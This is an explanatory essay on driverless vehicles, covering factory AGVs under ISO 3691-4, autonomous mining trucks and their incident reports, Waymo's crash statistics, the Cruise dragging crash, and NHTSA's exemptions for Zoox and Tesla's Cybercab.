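A factory owner controls the whole floor, including who may walk on it, whereas an army often has to cross ground it does not control. Factories have used driverless vehicles since the 1950s. Most of these vehicles are also slow, so factories alone cannot show whether low speed or control of the site made the driver unnecessary. Mines help separate these explanations, because a driverless haul truck can weigh 500 tonnes and travel as fast as a car in town.

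### From an overhead wire to a map

Engineers call a driverless industrial truck an automated guided vehicle. The first was a towing tractor that the American manufacturer Arthur "Mac" Barrett modified in 1953 to follow an overhead wire, according to SAE International (2023). His obituary in Modern Materials Handling, *Let's remember Mac Barrett, father of the AGV*, gives the year as 1954. Barrett named the product the Guide-O-Matic and called it a driverless vehicle. Installers soon moved the wire from the ceiling to a slot in the floor. Course slides from Texas A&M University date the first guided vehicle for assembly work to 1973.

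Wire guidance needs very little computing. *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a guide from the Austrian workers' accident insurer AUVA, explains that a current in a wire in the floor creates an electromagnetic field, which two coils under the vehicle pick up. If the vehicle drifts to one side, the voltages in the coils change, and the controller steers until they balance again. The vehicle does not have to recognise anything, but changing its route means laying a new wire.

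With laser navigation, a scanner on the truck detects reflectors on the walls and calculates the truck's position from a map of the reflectors. Ideally, the scanner can detect at least four reflectors from every point on the route. Newer vehicles don't need reflectors and instead match the outlines of walls, pillars and machines to a stored map. AUVA advises marking which objects on this map never move, since a truck that uses a stack of pallets to determine its position may lose track of where it is when a forklift removes the stack.

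A central computer usually assigns jobs and decides which truck goes first at a crossing. It reserves a section of the route for one truck and makes the next one wait, much as railway signals do. The computer has the plans of every truck, though not of people on foot, whereas drivers on a public road have to guess what other drivers will do.

Some newer trucks choose their own way around obstacles, which makes them harder to predict. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, studied how workers react to such a truck at a forklift factory in Hamburg. Ten employees stood still while the truck drove around them, and squeezed a trigger when they felt threatened. They squeezed it in 75 percent of the closest passes, 50 percent of the medium ones and 20 percent of the widest. They preferred a distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, measured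 to the centre of the truck. A test of ten people standing still is too limited to set a rule, but the result suggests that a truck can unsettle workers even when it is in no danger of hitting them.

### What the safety standard puts in place of a driver

DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a driverless truck as one whose safe operation does not depend on a driver. By this definition, neither a Level 2 nor a Level 3 car is driverless. ISO 3691-4 contains the main international rules for such trucks. The current edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), does not cover remote-controlled trucks or the additional hazards of public roads and military use.

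The standard sets requirements for the site as well as the truck. It distinguishes several kinds of zone, each with its own rules:

| Zone | What it is |
|---|---|
| Operating zone | The defined area in which the trucks work |
| Operating hazard zone | A part of that area where a person could come to harm, for example because there is little room beside the truck |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed area that keeps out unauthorised people |
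| Confined zone | An enclosed area that keeps out everyone |

ISO also defines a public zone, open to people with no training or awareness of the trucks, but leaves the added hazards there to other standards. The method therefore depends on knowing who might encounter the truck.

Where people and trucks share the floor, the truck has to detect anyone in its path, which it can do with a pressure-sensitive bumper or a scanner that watches the space ahead. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide to the previous edition of ISO 3691-4 by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, explains that the older European standard only required the detector to generate a signal that could stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so engineers must assess the detector and brakes together.

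The American National Standards Institute's summary *ISO 3691-4:2023* adds that the truck must be able to stop within the range of its detector. The brakes must also come on if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and the truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed. The truck responds automatically to these faults, which a human driver would otherwise have to notice and handle.

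The speed limit depends on the space around the truck and on whether its detector is active. In one example from the 2020 edition, a truck may travel at its full rated speed if its detector is active and it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead, which gives a person room to stand between the truck and a wall. If the detector is muted, the limit drops to 0.3 metres a second, about a fifth of walking speed, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings.

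Muting is necessary because a truck that stops for every nearby object could never enter a narrow aisle or pick up a pallet. Before switching off a detector, the system must reliably establish that the truck is in the right place. According to AUVA, this safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A hundred trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would accumulate 600,000 hours, so the fleet should average less than one such failure a year. A failure would injure someone only if they were in the way at the time.

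The employer has to prepare the site, keep the routes clear and maintain the equipment. AUVA's *Checkliste Fahrerlose Transportsysteme (FTS)*, a checklist for employers, includes checks that the scanners are undamaged and that the brakes and emergency stops work. By contrast, most car owners never inspect their sensors, and a carmaker cannot make them.

Even with these measures, meeting the standard doesn't make a truck safe everywhere. Jean-Christophe Blaise, an engineer at the French workplace safety institute INRS, writes in *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026) that scanners cannot deal with every situation a machine may meet. He concludes that safety still depends heavily on what each company does on its own site, including training and keeping the area uncluttered. A draft of the standard's next edition, DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), has separate clauses on lost communications and on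 testing sensors that watch the sides of the truck.

### What a worker can still override

Anyone near a factory truck can stop it. AUVA explains that emergency stop buttons must be easy to see and reach around the vehicle, and that pressing one must stop all the vehicle's movement.

After a fault, a trained operator can switch a driverless truck to manual mode and move it with a handset, usually connected by cable. This might be necessary if the truck has lost its wireless connection or has to leave a dirty patch of floor. Some trucks also carry a rider who can switch certain functions on or off, but ISO counts this person as neither a driver nor an operator. Staff at the central computer can change the trucks' jobs, but they usually need to only after a fault.

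Factory trucks differ from cars mainly in when a person takes over. A truck normally stops and waits for an operator, who then has time to understand the problem, while the driver of a Level 3 car may have to do so at 130 km/h. Nobody has to watch the truck all day in case it needs help, so manual control demands little of the vigilance that failed in Tempe.

### Why stopping works on a factory floor

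The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act and *a* the rate of braking. The first part is the distance it covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With the same response time of 0.3 seconds, a factory truck and a car on a motorway compare as follows:

| | Factory truck | Car |
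|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Braking rate | 1 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Distance before braking | 0.45 m | 9 m |
| Braking distance | 1.1 m | 64 m |
| Total distance | 1.6 m | 73 m |
| Time to stop | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

The car needs about 46 times the truck's distance to stop, although it brakes seven times as hard. The truck cannot brake as hard as a car because its load has to stay in place even during an emergency stop, but at 1.5 metres a second it does not need to.

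A short stopping distance also simplifies perception. A factory truck can stop for anything within a few metres, whether a person or an empty box, and a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds. A car that braked hard for every uncertain object 73 metres ahead would be unusable and might cause crashes behind it, so its software has to identify the object and predict its path, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

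Stopping quickly does not protect everyone, however. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the relevant clause of the 2020 edition, which excludes a person who steps into the truck's path or moves towards it. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) shows why designers find this case difficult. Its shuttle needed 0.8 seconds to stop from 3 metres a second. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.1 metres in that time, so the shuttle needed at least that much clear space beside its path. It often ran in places with less, and its developers always kept a safety driver on board.

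By the same calculation, the factory truck in the table would need about 2.5 metres of clear space on each side, because it takes longer to stop. Few factories can spare that much room, so most rely on marked routes, warning signals and workers who know not to step in front of a truck. A driver could watch for someone about to step out from behind a rack, although drivers miss people too.

Once the truck has stopped, it can usually stay there without harming anyone, because the central computer holds the trucks behind it and people can walk around it. A car that stops in a motorway lane depends on other drivers noticing it. A driver approaching at 30 metres a second who takes one second to start braking needs 94 metres to stop, and so must recognise from at least that far away that the car ahead is not moving.

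Even a factory has places where a truck should not stop. A fire door must close after an alarm even if something is in the way. AUVA therefore specifies a delay, typically about 20 seconds, so that a truck that has just entered the doorway can get out, and the central computer must not stop it there. A truck that loses power may also block an escape route, so staff must be able to push or tow it away. Planners can manage these exceptions because they know in advance where the doors and escape routes are.

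### Haul trucks that are neither light nor slow

In 2008 Codelco, Chile's state copper company, opened the Gabriela Mistral mine in the Atacama Desert with driverless trucks made by Komatsu. In December of that year, the mining company Rio Tinto began testing the same manufacturer's trucks at its West Angelas iron ore mine in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. A truck of this kind carries about 290 tonnes and weighs roughly 500 tonnes when full. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, its kinetic energy is

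½ × 500,000 × 11.1² ≈ 31 million joules.

A 1.5-tonne car travelling at 108 km/h has about 0.7 million joules of kinetic energy. The haul truck has about 46 times as much, yet mining companies removed its driver years before anyone could do the same for a car on a motorway. Low energy therefore cannot explain why the truck no longer needed a driver. But haul trucks are slower than motorway traffic, so this comparison does not prove that site control would be enough at every speed.

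Mines had strong financial reasons to automate. A truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers, and a company in the Pilbara often has to fly them in and house them. A driverless truck also keeps working through meal breaks and shift changes. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver and had loading and hauling costs about 15 percent lower.

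The truck finds its position by satellite and follows roads on a digital map of the mine. Radar and laser sensors detect obstacles, and a radio network connects the truck to a control system that assigns its destination and route. The state regulator, quoted by the Australian transport news site Fully Loaded, describes operators in control rooms at the mines and in Perth. Rio Tinto's Perth centre is about 1,500 kilometres from its Pilbara mines. The operators manage traffic and deal with exceptions but do not drive the trucks remotely.

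The mine also fits a satellite receiver and radio to the human-driven graders, water carts, service vehicles and supervisors' pickups that enter the driverless area, so the control system has their positions. A screen shows the driver the planned routes of nearby driverless trucks. People in the area can also carry a radio emergency stop that halts the trucks around them. Physical barriers and entry procedures keep out vehicles without the equipment.

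This is a working version of the check-in that engineers planned for American automated highways in the 1990s. The mine's operator can require it because he or she decides which vehicles enter. A motorway operator would have to equip every car and lorry, and find a way to deal with pedestrians and animals that carry no transmitter.

A mine's control system already has the position of almost everything that moves, so driverless vehicles there do not need a perfect sensor for every case. But they depend on that information. The map has to match the road, the network has to work, and the people in other vehicles have to understand what the screen shows. Mines have had accidents when each of these conditions failed.

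### How many trucks there are

Komatsu and its American competitor Caterpillar had each put roughly 700 driverless haul trucks into service by the end of 2024. The manufacturers' figures may include trucks that have since stopped working, but at this scale the industry is past the trial stage. In May 2025 the Chinese energy company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Each carries about 90 tonnes, much less than the largest trucks in Australia carry.

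Driverless haul trucks are still few compared with ordinary ones. A mine has to install the network, change its roads and retrain its staff, and it recovers these costs most easily if it is large and has many years of work ahead. A small quarry may have just as much control over its site and still find it cheaper to employ drivers.

Container ports use a similar arrangement at lower speeds. The Delta terminal in Rotterdam introduced driverless carriers in 1993, and the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg followed in 2002. The carriers move containers between the ships' cranes and the storage stacks at up to about 20 km/h, in an area normally closed to people. Human-driven lorries collect the containers on the other side of the stacks. By the mid-2020s, Singapore's new Tuas port had more than 200 driverless carriers. Driving in a port is even more predictable than in a mine because the ground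 is flat and paved, and no digging changes the roads.

### Collisions, near misses and missing figures

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator directed the truck to turn right and make a loop so that an excavator could load it. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the other drivers about it. The water cart was coming the other way. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart in its path but could not stop in time, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

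A loaded truck that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, an illustrative rate for a vehicle of this size, needs

11.1 × 0.3 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 34 metres

to stop, and takes almost six seconds. If a cart approaches at the same speed without braking, it covers another 65 metres in that time. The two vehicles would therefore need to start about 100 metres apart. A turn that begins at a shorter distance can cause a collision even if the truck's sensors and brakes work perfectly.

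The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of what the truck was about to do. Automation had removed the truck's driver and given the water cart's driver an extra display to monitor while driving at night. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in automated plants, but here the person monitoring was in a different vehicle. WorkSafe WA also blamed the poor procedures used to change roads in the control system. A driver in the truck might have noticed the missing junction, but better procedures would have prevented the mismatch.

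In a second incident, described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, a communications trailer failed and reduced the mine's radio coverage. Two driverless trucks stopped, as designed. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, but the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators were trying to board.

Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that a stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe to approach. In May 2021 WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider moving such trucks by remote control, or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody would have to climb aboard. A police officer or mechanic who walks up to a driverless car in a minimal risk condition also needs to know whether it is safe to approach.

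Weather can also cause failures in a system that depends on predictable roads. On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks slid on a wet road and collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reported that one was carrying ore at 27 km/h and the other was empty and travelling at 14 km/h. No workers were present. The state's code of practice included general advice to suspend work in adverse weather but nothing specific about heavy rain.

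Rain can greatly increase a truck's stopping distance. By the stopping formula, a truck travelling at 27 km/h, or 7.5 metres a second, stops in about 16 metres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but needs about 58 metres if a slippery road reduces its braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. Mine managers can close the road when it rains, but someone has to recognise that it has become too slippery. A driver might feel the truck begin to slide, although by then it could be too late to stop.

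Removing people from the truck also prevents some injuries when accidents do happen. In January 2018 lightning struck an empty driverless truck and made a front tyre explode. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 260* (2018) lists extensive damage to the cab, where a driver would have sat. The mine kept everyone away until the area was safe, and no workers were injured.

Human drivers also cause accidents. In July 2015 the driver of a haul truck did not notice a grader, a machine that levels the road, until after hitting it. The grader's operator had seen the truck coming, moved aside and stopped, according to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 240*. A driverless truck that had the grader's position would probably have slowed down. Keeping vehicles apart works only if people respect the boundary. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes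 supervisors who entered a controlled area without following the entry procedure and collided with a haul truck travelling at about 20 km/h.

These reports do not give an accident rate. The regulator publishes selected incidents so that other mines can learn from them, and does not compare them with the hours or distance the trucks have driven. Companies have more data but also an interest in presenting it favourably. Rio Tinto stated in 2018 that no injuries had been attributed to its driverless trucks since 2008. That may be accurate for its own mines, but it leaves out other companies, near misses and any injuries the company attributed to other causes.

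The accident data for factories are poorer. An older technical note by INRS mentions several serious accidents with automatically guided vehicles, but there is no reliable worldwide count. A study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, most of them caused by stationary robots. The researchers searched death records for keywords, so they could have missed a guided truck recorded only as a vehicle.

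By comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 614 deaths in forklift-related incidents from 2011 to 2017, or almost 88 a year. Death counts alone do not show how much safer driverless trucks are, because there are far more forklifts, they do more difficult work, and some of their drivers died when the machine tipped over. A fair comparison would need the hours each kind of truck worked among people and the injuries it caused. The existing evidence does suggest that driverless trucks are workable.

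### New cars that leave the assembly line by themselves

Car factories have recently begun to let the cars they build drive themselves. Employees normally drive each new car a short distance from the end of the assembly line to a test area or parking lot, then walk or ride back for the next one. BMW began testing driverless transfer at its plant in Dingolfing, Germany, in 2022 and later approved it for regular production. New cars there drive themselves more than a kilometre from the assembly halls, through a short test course, to the finishing area.

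Laser scanners along the route track the cars, and an external computer sends them steering, acceleration and braking commands by radio. Because the cars do not rely on their own sensors, BMW can use the system with ordinary models that it could not sell as self-driving cars. It also needs only one set of sensors for all the cars that use the route, whereas cars that found their own way would each need the equipment.

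BMW's in-plant system is very close to the externally guided steering that UN regulators refused to approve in 2005, because responsibility was unclear and there were no common data protocols. Neither problem arises inside the plant, where BMW owns the car, the road and the scanners. The same system on a public road would need agreements between many carmakers and road authorities.

Tesla uses the cars' own cameras and computers instead. In early 2025 it announced that new cars at its factory in Fremont, California, were driving themselves about 1.2 miles from the assembly line to the loading area. That spring it reported a total of more than 50,000 miles for Fremont and its Texas factory, or roughly 40,000 trips if a typical trip was about 1.2 miles. Tesla did not publish a count of interventions or collisions with the total, which therefore shows that the cars can do the job regularly but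 not how often they need help.

DGUV guidance on driverless vehicles at company sites assumes that technical and organisational measures can prevent harm there more fully than in public traffic. This assumption is not a measured result, but it fits both systems. A carmaker can set a low speed, repeat the same route thousands of times, tell employees to keep out of the way, and have someone nearby recover a car that stops. Once a new BMW leaves Dingolfing, it no longer has the scanners to guide it, so its buyer has to drive.

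## Driverless taxis and cars built without driver controls

Waymo has some of the control over its taxis that BMW has over cars inside its plant, although it cannot line a city's streets with scanners or tell pedestrians to keep out of the way. It manages its whole fleet, maintains the cars at depots, and decides which streets they use and when to suspend the service. It can also refuse a trip, whereas a private car has to go wherever its owner lives and works.

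### How Waymo emptied the driver's seat

Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, that have wide streets and almost no snow. Before carrying passengers in a new area, it uses cars with people at the wheel to map the lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic signals. A driverless car compares this map with what its cameras, radar and lidar detect, so its software already has the layout of each junction when it arrives. VaMP could not handle roadworks in 1995, and they still cause problems for driverless cars. When a road crew closes a lane, the map is wrong and the software has to detect the difference.

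The system is Level 4. A second computer and backup steering and brakes let the car stop or pull over after a fault. In Google's test cars, the person at the wheel could take over after a fault, but a driverless car has to keep going, get advice from a remote employee, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

Waymo expanded slowly at first and then quickly. In February 2023 it reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), a blog post, reports that Waymo was running driverless taxis in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026, and notes that the company discloses little about the size of its fleets. State figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

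Waymo still adds territory piece by piece. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. These are ordinary public streets, but Waymo chose and mapped them first.

### What the crash comparisons measure

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or shortly afterwards. Waymo groups its own reports by severity and divides the number in each group by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It compares these rates with a human benchmark, which its researchers calculate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. The comparison includes every crash, regardless of fault.

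Waymo's latest results cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes (841 ÷ 0.82), and Waymo's cars had about 185.

The reduction is 95 percent for crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) had reported 94 percent at 220 million miles, and an earlier Waymo update had reported 92 percent at 170 million. Each figure includes the data behind the previous one, so the three are not independent confirmations.

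The 95 percent reduction is based on a small number of crashes. After 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that driving 4 million miles a week prevented one serious crash every eight days. That implies human drivers would have one about every 4.2 million miles, or roughly 64 over 270 million miles, compared with about three for Waymo. With only three crashes, chance could affect the result a great deal, but even if Waymo would normally have had nine, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

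Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed analysis of about 56 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. Peer review makes an elementary mistake in the method less likely, but the study is still not independent of the company.

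Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. They found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, which partly answers the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the results don't show how Waymo compares with a sober professional driving a new car.

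Several other features of the data deserve caution:

- Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash, while Waymo has to report its own. Waymo argued in 2023 for comparing only events that people would typically report. Serious crashes suffer less from this problem because people rarely leave them unreported.
- Quartz (2026) describes the human drivers as "traveling identical routes", but Waymo claims only that they drove in the same areas over the same period. Its online safety data use benchmarks for surface streets, so they do not establish how the cars compare on motorways. The cars also keep to streets that Waymo has mapped.
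- Nearly half the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard's figures show. An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person on board. This lowers Waymo's injury count without any better driving. It can't explain the whole difference, however, because Quartz also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

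There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on the streets where they operate. But it covers only one company's system in chosen places, and is weak evidence of how safe another maker's car would be.

### How many miles would prove a lower death rate

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made the same calculation as the one given earlier for Google's cars, with an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance a fleet must drive without a death is then

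−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its fleet had covered 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

Passing that figure doesn't prove anything by itself, because the calculation applies only if nobody has died. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a stopped Waymo before another driver hit him and fled.

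It is tempting to leave such deaths out, since Waymo's cars seem to have done nothing wrong. But the national average counts every death, including those in which one of the vehicles was merely standing in the way. A fair comparison has to count them for Waymo as well, or remove similar cases from the human figure. With one or more deaths, the distance needed for the same confidence rises:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
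|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If the fleet drove 50 million miles a quarter and had two deaths in total, it would reach the required distance around the start of 2028. Each further death would push the date back.

Estimating the death rate itself takes much longer. If a fleet's true rate were the national average, estimating it to within 20 percent would require about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at 200 million miles a year. Testing the injury rate is quicker because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so the equivalent test needed only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

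The arithmetic also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant and that crashes are independent of one another. Neither assumption fits well. Waymo changes its software often, so miles from 2023 measure the safety of an older version. Every car also runs much the same software, so one unusual event can affect hundreds of them on the same evening, which rarely happens with human drivers. The average of 1.09 also covers rural roads and motorways, where the risks differ from those on city streets. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would need other methods. Regulators ended up letting companies accumulate most of these miles with paying passengers on board.

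### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its fallback after a side impact was to pull over, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

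A human driver might well have hit her too, because she landed in front of the taxi with very little warning. The taxi's second movement, which dragged her, is harder to excuse, because a driver would almost certainly have realised that a person was under the car and stayed still. The taxi had nobody on board, and the dragging lasted only a few seconds, so a remote assistant had little chance to prevent it.

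The crash also complicates the idea that a driverless car should leave the travel lane whenever it can. Bryant Walker Smith's test for a minimal risk condition is whether the car could still have reached the shoulder. Cruise's car could, but it caused much of the harm by trying to. A fallback therefore requires software that can detect what has just happened, as well as working steering and brakes. The software is most likely to get this wrong after a crash, when the scene looks unlike anything in normal driving.

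California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of showing officials a video that ended before the dragging began. Cruise disputed this but later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. When a car has no driver, the company's own recording is often the main evidence of what happened, so regulators depend heavily on the company to hand it over.

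### When stopping gets in the way

Most driverless taxi failures are less violent. The car stops, nobody inside can move it, and other people have to deal with the obstruction.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions, and the company suspended the service. Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm its decision. So many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

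Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question within the same minute, 70 assistants are on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 140 questions a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes. On a normal day, questions arrive at different times, so the same staff can easily keep up. A thousand human drivers would also have been slow and confused at the dark signals, but they wouldn't all have depended on the same office for help.

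The problem is more serious when driverless cars block emergency crews. In early March 2026 a driverless Waymo held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. The crash data that companies report to the government seldom include such delays, so a fleet could have an excellent injury record even if one of its cars had caused a death by blocking an ambulance.

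In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that robotaxis had driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones, and frozen on flooded roads and at busy junctions. After the letter, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke.

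Nobody has published a rate for these incidents that would allow a comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances. But a human driver usually understands a police officer's shout or wave and moves within seconds, whereas driverless software has to recognise the gesture, or someone has to contact the company.

### What remote staff and emergency crews can do

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's remote staff give advice and do not drive the cars. Some of these staff work in the Philippines, which several senators disliked. In a later letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

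That is about 43 cars for each assistant. The assistants can't watch the road as Uber's operator was meant to, and the design doesn't require them to. When a car meets something unclear, such as a lane that may be closed, it sends an assistant its camera views and a question. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether it can follow the advice safely. This works when the car has stopped or is moving slowly, but it can't protect a pedestrian who steps out four seconds ahead, so the crash record depends on the software.

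An emergency crew standing beside the car may need to know that it will not move while they work around it, as did the operators who approached the stalled haul trucks in Western Australia. Or the crew may need the car out of the way at once. A responder can speak to the company's staff, who can instruct the car to stay put or suggest a way out. If the car has a steering wheel and pedals, and the staff have switched off automated driving, a police officer can also get in and drive it away.

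Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link to a remote human operator, and companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services. Officials can close off an area by electronic message, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it. The DMV's accompanying rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a responder's call. Police, who previously had nobody to ticket when they stopped a driverless car, can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when one breaks a traffic law.

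Two minutes is reasonable for keeping a fleet away from a fire that will burn for an hour, but it would have been no improvement for the ambulance in Austin. The rules also depend on a working connection and enough staff. San Francisco's power cut strained both, and a large earthquake would test them at the same time.

### A car with no driver can still have a steering wheel

Waymo's taxis operate without a driver but still have driver controls. Companies that want to remove the controls have to deal with the federal equipment standards that hindered Google.

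| Vehicle | Steering wheel and pedals | Position under federal equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Yes | Built to the existing standards |
| Tesla's Model Y taxis | Yes | Built to the existing standards |
| Zoox's taxi | No | Temporary exemption from parts of eight standards |
| Tesla's Cybercab | No | Certified by Tesla; NHTSA is examining the basis |

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet the standards can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors applied in January 2018 for a Cruise car without a steering wheel and later withdrew the request. In February 2020 NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle to Nuro, for a small delivery vehicle without mirrors or a windscreen. This was a much easier case because the vehicle was limited to 25 mph and had no room for people.

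Zoox took longer because its vehicle carries passengers. The vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and a top speed of 120 km/h. In July 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and, in December 2024, reported several apparent failures to comply, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). In August 2025 the agency let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles on condition that the company withdraw its claims of compliance.

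On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted an exemption that allowed paid rides. It runs for two years from 31 July and covers parts of the standards on wipers, defrosting, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and occupant protection (NHTSA, 2026). The agency found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards.

That finding concerns the equipment, such as whether the brakes work as well without a pedal. Whether the software drives well is a separate matter, and Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA still wanted to make sure of it. The agency therefore attached conditions that it can change as the vehicles gain experience. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main ones:

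- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. They must also be in the United States, according to The Straits Times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent danger.

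Much of this resembles the rules of a mine or factory, except that a regulator sets them instead of the owner. The last condition is an emergency stop for an entire fleet, although stopping hundreds of taxis in traffic would need more care than stopping a haul truck. Zoox also still needed permission from the states, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, and California requires several permits. The company had 105 vehicles in July, well below the limit of 2,500.

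### Tesla's Cybercab

The limit matters more to Tesla, which wants to build a cheap two-seat taxi in very large numbers. It began producing the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in April 2026. On 3 September it put a few into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. That claim depends heavily on which standards apply, because a manufacturer can try to show that a rule that refers to a driver's foot does not apply to a car without a driver.

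NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency estimated that there were 1,000 vehicles and proposed to examine how far Tesla had relied on judging that some safety standards did not apply. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so Tesla did not need advance approval. But if NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla will need an exemption, a rule change or a different car.

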